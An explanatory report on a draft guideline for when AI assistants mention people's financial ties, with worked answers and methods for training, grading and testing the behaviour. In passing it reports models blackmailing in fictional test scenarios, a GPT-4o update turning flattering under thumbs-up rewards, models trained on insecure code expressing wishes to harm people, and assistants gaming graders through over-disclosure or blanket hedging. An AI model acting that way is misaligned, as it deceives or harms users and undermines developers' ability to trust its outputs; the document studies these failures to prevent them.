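Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), an exploratory note, includes draft text on the similar problem of when an assistant should raise something the user hasn't asked about. Under the draft, the assistant should be open about changing the subject, for example by writing "One thing that I'll flag separately". Whether to raise the point depends on the stakes and how receptive the user is likely to be, and the assistant should hold back if the user might find it preachy or irrelevant. In one example, a senator's aide asks which health bills to prioritise.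 The ideal answer picks out the politically promising ones, then separately mentions a pandemic preparedness bill that wouldn't win many votes but could matter enormously.

The clause follows Forethought on openness and stakes but not on receptiveness, because Dr Lind's greatest admirers would be the least receptive to news of her fees and may need it most. Forethought's draft also suggests asking whether the user would, in hindsight, thank the assistant for questioning how they had framed a decision. That test works better here, since someone who had switched drugs on Dr Lind's advice would probably have wanted to know about her fees.

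### Good and bad answers

Suppose a user writes that Dr Lind's patients tolerate the new drug better, and asks whether to talk to a doctor about switching. A good answer would be:

> Yes, it's worth asking. Dr Lind gives no figures for her own patients, and the drug's maker paid her $30,000 in consulting fees in 2025. In the trial she cites, about 6 in 100 patients on each drug stopped taking it because of side effects, so the trial isn't evidence that the new one is easier to tolerate. Patients on the new drug did have slightly fewer heart attacks. Your doctor can tell you whether that difference matters for you.

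A bad answer would be "Dr Lind is on the company's payroll, so of course she likes the drug." "Payroll" makes a consultant sound like an employee, and "of course" attributes a motive to her. The user also learns nothing about side effects. Another bad answer would be "Yes, a leading cardiologist finds that patients tolerate it better." This sounds more helpful, but it relies on her authority and leaves out a reason to question it.

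Next, suppose a user asks whether Mr Archer's companies will really move abroad if the regulation passes. The assistant could write:

> It's hard to say. Mr Archer predicts that they will, but he gave no dates or destinations. His fund's latest filing shows that, as of 30 September 2026, it held shares in three companies that would have to pay for the changes. I found no announcement of a move by any of the three.

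The assistant shouldn't write "Mr Archer is only threatening to leave because he wants to protect his shares." That attributes a motive to him and doesn't answer whether he would actually leave. An investor who stands to lose money might be making an empty threat, but he might also have a good reason to carry it out.

For Ms Rowe, the user just wants a summary of the article in the local paper. A good one would be:

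> Ms Rowe, who lives next door to the site, says the building would break the local height limit and make the street noisier at night. The plans show a height of 14 metres, and the limit is 12.

A bad one would be "Ms Rowe, who may be a director of a rival developer, is worried about the value of her house." This includes an unconfirmed match from a company filing and a guess about what worries her, but leaves out the height limit, the part of her objection that anybody can check.

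Finally, suppose a user is debating Mr Archer tomorrow and asks for "everything on his money, so I can show he's a liar". The assistant isn't volunteering his shareholdings here, because the user has asked for them. Nor should it refuse merely because the request is one-sided. The October 2025 Model Spec tells models that they should generally help users argue for one side, and gives the example of an argument for limiting city buildings to three storeys. A good answer would be:

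> His fund's latest filing shows that, as of 30 September 2026, it held shares in three companies that would have to pay for the changes. You could ask him, "You've invested in companies that this rule would cost money. What evidence do you have that they'd leave?" The filing doesn't show that he's lying, and if you say he is, he can ask you to prove it. His claim that the rule repeats an existing law is easier to rebut, because the existing law doesn't require companies to publish safety reports and this rule does.

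A bad answer would supply the line "You're lying to protect your portfolio." That line could expose the user to a defamation claim, and it would let Mr Archer talk about the insult instead of the regulation. If the user sells regulatory compliance advice, the assistant should also warn them that Mr Archer may bring that up.

The answer should be different if the opponent is Ms Rowe and the user is the company that wants to build next door. The assistant can help the company respond to her points about height and noise, but it shouldn't help the company search for her employer or debts.

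### What operators and users may switch off

In OpenAI's scheme, the clause belongs at user level, alongside truthfulness and objectivity. OpenAI wants those defaults to change only when someone explicitly asks, so that they don't "quietly drift based on vibes". At guideline level, the model might drop the clause because a user sounded fond of Dr Lind. At root level, the clause would prevent harmless changes, such as when a translation service wants the article in French with nothing added, or a user is tired of hearing about consulting fees.

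Operators shouldn't be able to switch the clause off for some people and not others. Suppose the drug's maker runs an assistant for patients and tells it to mention the ties of the drug's critics, but not Dr Lind's. The October 2025 Model Spec may allow this, because an operator can explicitly override the rule against misleading users, although OpenAI's usage policies forbid some forms of intentional deception. The Spec is stricter where users expect objectivity, particularly in ChatGPT itself. There, the assistant must not let outside customisation introduce biases or omissions that could make it harder for users to form informed opinions.

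A developer could close most of this gap by requiring operators to turn the clause off for everybody or nobody. But the drug's maker could still turn it off for everybody to hide Dr Lind's fees. So there should be one exception: if the operator pays somebody whom the assistant quotes in the operator's favour, the assistant should always mention the payment.

Switching off the clause also shouldn't allow the assistant to lie when a user asks about Dr Lind's fees. In one of OpenAI's examples, an operator allows only metric units and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. The assistant should explain that it can't answer in miles, then give the distance in kilometres. An assistant asked about Dr Lind's fees could likewise say that it can't discuss people's finances in this product and suggest checking the public register.

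### Why the clause needs reasons

The clause gives short reasons for its default and for its limit on discussing motives. In January 2026, Anthropic announced that it had replaced a list of standalone principles for its Claude models with a constitution that explains why the models should behave in certain ways. Anthropic accepts that specific rules can make a model more predictable and easier to test. But the people writing rules can't foresee every situation, and a model may apply a rule badly in one they missed. Anthropic keeps firm rules, which it calls hard constraints, for some especially high-stakes behaviours.

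OpenAI puts more weight on written rules than Anthropic does, partly because they give people something specific to disagree with. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", the model would have to decide for itself what that meant. Anthropic wrote its constitution primarily for Claude, while OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people.

Dr Lind's case shows why a rule without reasons isn't enough. Suppose the clause said only "mention payments from a drug's maker". Dr Lind has never taken a fee, but the company has publicly promised to build a research institute and make her its director if the drug sells well. She has more to gain than most consultants, yet the rule doesn't cover her. The rule exists because users can't allow for an interest they don't know about, and a model that knows this is more likely to mention the promise.

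Explaining the reason for a rule can also stop a model from applying it too widely. Suppose Mr Archer tells the interviewer, "I'm against it because it would cost me a fortune." A model that had learned only to avoid discussing motives might leave this out of a summary. But the clause limits talk of motives because a payment doesn't reveal what somebody believes. Here Mr Archer has stated his reason himself, so the assistant can quote him.

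An assistant given only reasons could go too far in the other direction. Users don't know about Ms Rowe's mortgage either, so it might conclude that it should look that up too. The clause therefore prohibits searching for a private person's ties. A firm rule suits this case because a mistake could do her serious harm and a search would rarely be justified. Materiality depends on too many details for a firm rule to work.

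### Examples that are too easy

Most guidelines of this kind also need examples, which can be less useful than they look. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the October 2026 Model Spec is that many of its new examples have "overdetermined answers". Several considerations support the same answer, so neither a model nor a reader learns what to do when they conflict. OpenAI had set itself a higher standard in March, when it said its examples often use hard prompts near an important decision boundary.

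In an overdetermined example about Dr Lind, the drug's maker might have paid her $2 million last month, nobody else has studied the drug, and the user is about to take it on her advice. The assistant would mention the money under almost any policy except never volunteering conflicts of interest. The example therefore doesn't show which of the three facts matters, and a model that learned from it might mention only enormous payments.

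Two harder examples would be more useful. Suppose the company paid Dr Lind $1,500 for a single talk three years ago, and a user asks whether her patients' experience is a good reason to switch drugs. In the first example, nobody has published anything else about the side effects. The assistant should probably mention the talk, because the user has only her word to go on. In the second, a large independent trial has compared the side effects, so the assistant should probably leave the talk out. The explanation with each example should give that reason.

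Some people would leave the talk out of both answers because the payment was small and old. That disagreement makes the first example worth publishing, since it commits the developer to an answer that outsiders can argue with.

Examples of bad answers can also be too obviously wrong. Few developers need to teach a leading model not to write "You're lying to protect your portfolio." A better example is the answer that calls Dr Lind "a leading cardiologist" and leaves out her fees, because a model might well write it and a user would probably be pleased with it.

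## Training and testing the behaviour

A developer that wants the draft clause to be the default everywhere has to train the model to follow it and then check what the model learned. It would be simpler to paste the clause into the standing instructions that the assistant reads before every conversation. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports that such instructions can make a substantial difference to how Claude handles politics, though they don't always work. A business that builds its own product on the model also writes its own instructions, and may leave the clause out.

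### From a written clause to a habit

Recent accounts of training on written principles describe similar steps. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, explain how Anthropic does it, and Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, applied much the same recipe to a small open model. For the clause on ties, the steps could be:

1. The model trains on made-up articles and stories in which AI assistants follow the clause and explain why.
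2. A model answers questions about people like Dr Lind with the clause in its instructions. A person or another model checks each answer against the clause, then rewrites it or throws it out if it falls short. The developer removes the clause from the instructions and trains the model on the questions and answers alone, so that it learns to answer this way without having the clause in front of it.
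3. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person, or another model reading the clause, picks the better one.
4. The model writes many new answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. This is reinforcement learning.

Developers usually use the comparisons in step 3 to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the standard formula is:

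chance that a judge prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b))

Training adjusts the reward model's scores until the win rates they predict fit the judges' choices. An answer that scores one point more than its rival should win about 73% of the time, and one that scores three points more should win about 95%. The reward model learns whatever the judges tend to prefer, even if they weren't thinking about the clause.

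In Constitutional AI, an older method, a model also criticises and revises its own answers using written principles before reinforcement learning. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), this made models less harmful but less helpful. Khursheed and colleagues skipped the reward model and had a Claude model score each answer against their constitution.

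One form of reinforcement learning compares several answers to the same question. Suppose the model writes four summaries of Dr Lind's article and the grader gives them 9, 6, 5 and 4. The average is 6, so training makes the first summary more likely and the last two less likely. If all four get 9, the model learns nothing from that question. The training questions therefore need to include cases that the model sometimes gets wrong.

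The quality of the example answers in step 2 matters a lot. Kutasov and colleagues wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional scenarios where it could, for instance, blackmail somebody. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant behaved well reduced the misbehaviour rate from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set, in which users asked for advice on their own ethical dilemmas, reduced it to about 1%. But when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%.

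This suggests that a developer should collect examples that explain why the assistant mentioned Dr Lind's fees but left out a $14 lunch, not just thousands of correct disclosures. Some could show a magazine editor asking whether to add a note about a contributor's shares.

Disclosure is very different from blackmail, though. Khursheed and colleagues also found that giving reasons for rules made little difference in their experiments, but the reasons they tested were rather strange. For example, one version of their constitution justified its rule against causing harm by citing America's lead in AI. Their result is a reason to test the explanations in the clause, but not to leave them out.

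The clause probably also needs to be specific. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained only to do roughly what is "good for humanity" behaved quite well, but more specific principles gave better control over the behaviour they covered. A general commitment to honesty may not teach a model what to do about people who share a name or contracts that have expired.

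*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a more flexible approach, training a model to check a draft against whatever principles it receives and then revise the draft. This would suit a developer that expects to amend the clause, or a newspaper that wants its own version. It also leaves a record of why the model added or removed a mention of a tie.

Later training can undo all of this if it rewards something else. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, which the Model Spec discouraged. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. Such a reward could also discourage a model from disclosing conflicts of interest, since Dr Lind's admirers might well give a thumbs-down to any answer that mentions her fees. Khursheed and colleagues found that a model trained on a constitution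 still learned to break its rules once later training rewarded it for doing so.

### How a model could learn the wrong lesson

OpenAI warns that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave badly in new situations. If every training example with a material tie involves a drug company, for instance, the model may learn to mention money whenever a drug's name appears.

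The likeliest failure is an assistant that brings up somebody's interests in nearly every answer. A disclosure looks candid, and a hurried grader may reward it without asking whether the user needed it. Suppose the grader adds 1 point for mentioning a material tie and takes off *c* points for mentioning one that is irrelevant or false. If *p* is the chance that a tie is real and material, mentioning it raises the average score when:

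p > c ÷ (1 + c)

With no penalty, the assistant does best by always mentioning something. With a penalty of 1 point, it gains on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%, and with a penalty of 3 points, the chance must be above 75%. If the penalty is very large, the assistant will keep quiet about nearly everyone, including Dr Lind. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which rewards models for matching their stated principles, carried a similar risk, so the researchers added ordinary instruction training to keep the models from refusing every request.

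Developers can spot over-disclosure by counting how often disclosures appear in answers about people with no relevant tie, and how often the same stock sentence appears in answers on unrelated subjects. Both counts will rise if the assistant is over-disclosing.

A second danger is that the assistant becomes cynical about people in general. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a way to think about this in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their account, a language model first learns to imitate a huge range of characters from the text it reads, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Training on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would have given it. This would explain why models trained to write insecure code without being asked have gone on to express a wish to harm people, since a programmer who sneaks security holes into someone's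 code is probably malicious in other ways too.

The experiments that Marks and colleagues describe concern other behaviour, so applying them to conflicts of interest is an inference. Suppose thousands of training answers mention that an expert takes money from a company. A careful editor might write such answers, but so might someone who thinks all experts are corrupt. If every example casts doubt on the person, the answers fit the cynic at least as well as the editor. The Assistant might then become more suspicious of unpaid experts, the user's doctor or the user.

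The remedy would be to include training answers that a cynic wouldn't give. In these, the assistant could say that a paid expert is right and show the evidence, correct a user who calls Dr Lind a shill, or leave out a trivial payment. The prompts matter too. When researchers changed them so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, training on the same code no longer made the model broadly malicious. By the same logic, a long list of somebody's payments is safer as a training answer if the user asked for a complete list.

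Marks and colleagues also recommend training an assistant to say that it can't reveal something rather than pretend not to know, because learning to pretend may teach it to lie more widely. This is another reason for an assistant to admit when an operator has banned the subject of money.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. A model might learn to copy a stock phrase without becoming more suspicious. A developer could check for this by having the model rate how much to trust a set of unpaid experts before and after the training. Lower ratings afterwards would suggest cynicism. If the ratings didn't fall but the model made more needless disclosures, that would suggest a verbal habit.

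The assistant could also learn to raise ties only against people the user dislikes. Mr Archer's opponents will enjoy reading about his shares and his fans won't, so a reward based on their ratings would teach the model to mention his shares more often to his opponents. The overall disclosure rate wouldn't reveal this. If the two groups are equally large, an assistant that mentions the shares to 90% of opponents and 50% of fans has the same average as one that mentions them to 70% of each group.

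### Four versions of the same question

A developer can look for these problems with paired prompts, which are test questions that are identical except for one detail. Suppose it writes 100 questions about what various experts have said, each in four versions. In every version of the question about Dr Lind, she makes the same claim about the same heart drug, and only the records the assistant can find are different. The table shows how often the assistant volunteers a tie in each group, how common each situation is among real questions about named people, and what would happen over 10,000 such questions. All the figures are invented for illustration.

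| What the records show | Ties volunteered in the test | Share of real questions | Ties volunteered in 10,000 real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug's maker paid her (material tie) | 70 of 100 | 5% | 350 |
| A maker of hearing aids paid her (irrelevant tie) | 15 of 100 | 10% | 150 |
| Nobody paid her (no tie) | 2 of 100 | 83% | 166 |
| The drug's maker paid a different Dr Lind (namesake) | 8 of 100 | 2% | 16 |
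| Total | 95 of 400 | 100% | 682 |

In the test, the assistant volunteered a tie 95 times, and 70 of those disclosures were warranted, a precision of about 74%. It also missed 30 of the 100 material ties.

In real use, the same assistant would do much worse. Only 350 of the 682 ties it volunteered, or 51%, would be warranted. Another 150 would be true but irrelevant, and the remaining 182 would be false.

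Only the mix of questions differs between the test and real use. The test has one person with no tie for every person with a material one, while real use has almost 17. A 2% error rate on 8,300 questions produces 166 false disclosures, nearly half as many as the 350 warranted ones. This base-rate effect appears whenever a test contains a much larger share of the cases of interest than real use does.

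The mix also affects what the developer should fix first. Catching 90% of material ties instead of 70% would raise precision in real use from 51% to about 58%. Cutting the error rate in the no-tie group from 2% to 0.5% would raise it from 51% to about 63%. Namesake errors would produce only 16 of the 182 false disclosures, although they look alarming in the test. They still deserve attention, because a claim that fits another person's real payment record is easier to believe and harder for Dr Lind to disprove.

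A group of 100 is too small to measure a rate of 2% precisely. With 2 errors in 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%, and precision in real use from 65% down to 32%. The developer should run thousands of questions in the no-tie group. It should also estimate the shares in the third column from real conversations, because a tool for investors will get a very different mix from a homework helper.

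### Changing sides, fame and employers

The four groups don't show whether the assistant treats people alike. To find out, the developer can keep the tie, the claim and the evidence the same and change something that shouldn't matter:

- The person belongs to one political party or the other.
- The person is famous or little known.
- The person is criticising the assistant's maker or one of its rivals.
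- The user admires the person or can't stand them.

The clause deliberately protects private people like Ms Rowe, so an assistant that mentions Mr Archer's ties more often than hers is working as intended. A fair test of the effect of fame would compare two cardiologists who both write for magazines, only one of whom is famous.

Suppose the assistant mentions the tie for 70 of 100 critics of its maker, but for only 50 of 100 critics of a rival. The gap is 20 percentage points. The usual 95% margin of error is:

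1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.13

The gap is 20 points, with a margin of error of about 13 points. This is good evidence of unequal treatment, but the size of the gap is still uncertain. To reduce the margin to 5 points, the developer would need about 700 questions on each side.

That formula ignores the pairing. Suppose the assistant mentioned the tie only for the maker's critic in 25 of the 100 pairs, only for the rival's critic in 5, and treated both critics the same in the other 70. The gap is still 20 points, but the margin shrinks to about 10 points because some questions prompt a disclosure whoever the critic is attacking.

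The questions also need varied wording. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write neutral passages on 14 political topics in 16 languages, and measured where each passage fell between the same model's arguments for and against. About 88% of the variation was between passages by the same model on the same topic in the same language, mostly because the prompts were worded differently. Asking one question a hundred times would therefore mainly measure the model's reaction to that question. Language accounted for most of the remaining variation, and the model for far less, so a test only in English could miss a bias that appears in Arabic or Thai.

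### What tests of political bias can offer

Developers already run tests of this kind on politics. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic covered from five angles, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. OpenAI's models stayed close to objective on neutral and slightly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on charged ones, especially the liberal ones.

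A test of how the assistant handles conflicts of interest could word its questions from the five angles used in OpenAI's evaluation. For example, "What does Dr Lind say about the new drug?" is neutral, while "Why does anyone still listen to this pharma shill?" is charged. OpenAI left web search out of its evaluation, but this test has to include it, because the assistant may need to look up a payment and may find the wrong Dr Lind.

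Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of requests that approached the same topic from opposing political sides. It gave separate scores for whether the model engaged equally well with both, whether it acknowledged other views, and whether it refused. Separate scores matter because an assistant can look fair by saying very little.

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) test models by asking for praise or criticism of matched subjects, such as Obama and Reagan. They found two ways a model could cheat if it were graded on a single score. A model that hedges about everybody scores well on balance but badly on helpfulness, and one that goes along with whatever the user wants scores well on helpfulness but badly on balance.

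Phan and colleagues trained a small model to be both balanced and helpful. For some of the training questions, they multiplied a score for balance by a score for helpfulness, so a useless answer earned nothing, however balanced it was. The model's balance score rose from 21% to 62% and its helpfulness score from 52% to 95%. An assistant that never mentions anybody's ties would likewise be unhelpful while treating both parties exactly alike, so a developer should read the results of the swaps alongside the 70% for material ties.

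Scores from different tests are hard to compare. Four leading models scored between 94% and 97% for even-handedness on Anthropic's test in 2025. Anthropic has since reported 99% for its Claude 5.5 models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run site The Stochastic Parrot. GPT-5.5 scored only 38% for balance in the test by Phan and colleagues, which looks for subtler differences in tone. The Stochastic Parrot also tried its own 36 pairs of mirrored prompts on two of the Claude models, and a judge from another company found 34 to 36 of them even-handed. With so few pairs, even a perfect score is compatible with a true rate of about 90%.

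Most of these tests focus on American politics, but Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports a Swedish study in which six models produced roughly 148,000 texts on 107 issues. Five were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender. The study used 77 writing tasks, from analyses to social media posts. A test of how assistants handle conflicts of interest should vary the task too, since an assistant that handles a summary well might still use an insinuating word like "conveniently" in a post it drafts for a user.

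A published test can also become training material. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) generated 3,240 new pairs in the categories of Anthropic's test and used them to train for even-handedness. This is reasonable, but Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios close to a test improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour on broader checks. A developer should therefore keep part of its test out of training, and that part should cover professions and kinds of tie that are absent from the training data.

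### Grading the answers

One overall mark wouldn't show the developer what to fix. Each answer needs at least four:

- Truth: does the tie belong to this person, and are the amount and date right?
- Relevance: is the tie material?
- Wording: is the tie next to the claim it affects, in plain words and without exaggeration?
- Motive attribution: does the answer state or hint at why the person made the claim?

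The answer "Dr Lind is on the company's payroll, so of course she likes the drug" scores well on relevance and badly on the other three criteria. An answer that leaves out a material tie should fail on relevance, or an answer that mentions no ties would get full marks. If the developer also uses the marks as a training reward, it should multiply them or set the total to zero when an answer states a false tie. Otherwise, a well-worded false answer could score higher than a true one that is worded clumsily.

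Graders need detailed definitions. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a definition of harassment that runs to more than 300 lines. Every rule settles a borderline case so that graders don't have to rely on their own assumptions. A definition of motive attribution would have to cover the word "unsurprisingly", quotations from critics, and suggestive timelines.

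*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test in which each question has a short note on what counts as a good answer. People label made-up answers as good or bad, and the researchers check that a grader using the note agrees with those labels. A model then scores each real answer five times, and the median is used. GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 87% of the time. But OpenAI's 596 questions cover 225 parts of the Model Spec, an average of fewer than three each, so a high overall score would show almost nothing about how well a model follows a single clause on conflicts of interest.

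Editors can judge relevance and wording well, and media lawyers can spot a defamatory implication that an editor might miss. The panel should also include people with different politics. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which Republicans and Democrats both saw a left-leaning slant in language models' answers. If people on both sides notice the same slant, a developer can't easily dismiss it as partisanship.

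Panel members will sometimes disagree, and the percentage of answers on which they agree can be flattering. Suppose two editors each find motive attribution in 10% of answers, and give the same verdict on 85% of them. If they had flagged answers at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 82%. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

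Here kappa is 0.03 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The editors agree only slightly more than chance would predict about which answers attribute a motive, so the developer should rewrite the definition before using their verdicts for training. For comparison, the two English-speaking raters in the study by Amayuelas and colleagues had a kappa of 0.60.

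The developer will need a model to grade thousands of answers. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders agreed 85% of the time. But two models can agree because they make the same mistake. If the assistant and the grader both wrongly attribute the article to the Dr Lind in Oregon, the grader will mark a false disclosure as true. The developer should therefore give the grader the correct records with each question.

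Three other checks would help. The developer can include answers with known faults and count how many the grader catches. It can submit the same answer twice, once about a critic of the company that made the grader and once about a critic of a rival, and compare the scores. It can also use one company's model as the grader in training and another's in testing, as Phan and colleagues did, so that the assistant can't pass just by learning what the training grader rewards.

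People should still read a sample of the graded answers. In its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic reports that a manual check found GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer was polite but didn't do what the user had asked. Amayuelas and colleagues had three models grade the same pairs, and the share each model called even-handed ranged from 86% to 97%. The three agreed on which topics were worst and which side fared better. A model grader's comparisons are therefore probably more reliable than its absolute scores.

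### After release

Once the assistant is in use, the developer can measure precision by checking a random sample of the ties it volunteers. In the invented example, a sample of 200 would put precision at 51%, give or take about 7 points. Missed ties are much harder to find, because the other 9,318 answers contain only 150 of them and a random sample of 200 would include about three. Reviewers would do better to select answers that rely on a named expert and search the payment registers for those people, reading only as much of the user's conversation as they need.

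Small percentages can mislead here too. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because users rarely ask politically slanted questions. At 0.01%, an assistant that gives a billion answers a day would still give 100,000 that show such signs. For conflicts of interest, a more useful figure would be the error rate among answers that discuss a named person's claims.

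The developer should rerun the whole test after every update, since further training that rewards pleasing users could remove the behaviour. It should also publish the results. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should describe how they train models to follow their published guidelines and report how well it works. For the clause on ties, that could mean publishing the precision figure, the share of material ties missed and the gaps found in the swaps.

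A correction form for people named in answers can reveal mistakes that reviewers miss. If Dr Lind says that the fees were paid to someone else, the developer should stop the assistant from volunteering them while a person checks the record, and give her a decision by a fixed date. If she is right, the developer should add the case to its test in several wordings, using both her name and others. Without those additions, it may fix the answer about Dr Lind but leave the same mistake for other cardiologists who have namesakes.

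People could also misuse the form to hide true ties. Mr Archer, for example, could report his shareholding as an error every time an assistant mentions it. The developer should ask for evidence, such as a later filing, and restore the disclosure if he has none.

Complaints, like lawsuits, push a developer towards making the assistant stay silent about conflicts of interest, because users can't complain about conflicts they never heard of. Reviewers therefore have to keep looking for conflicts the assistant failed to mention, even when complaints fall to zero.
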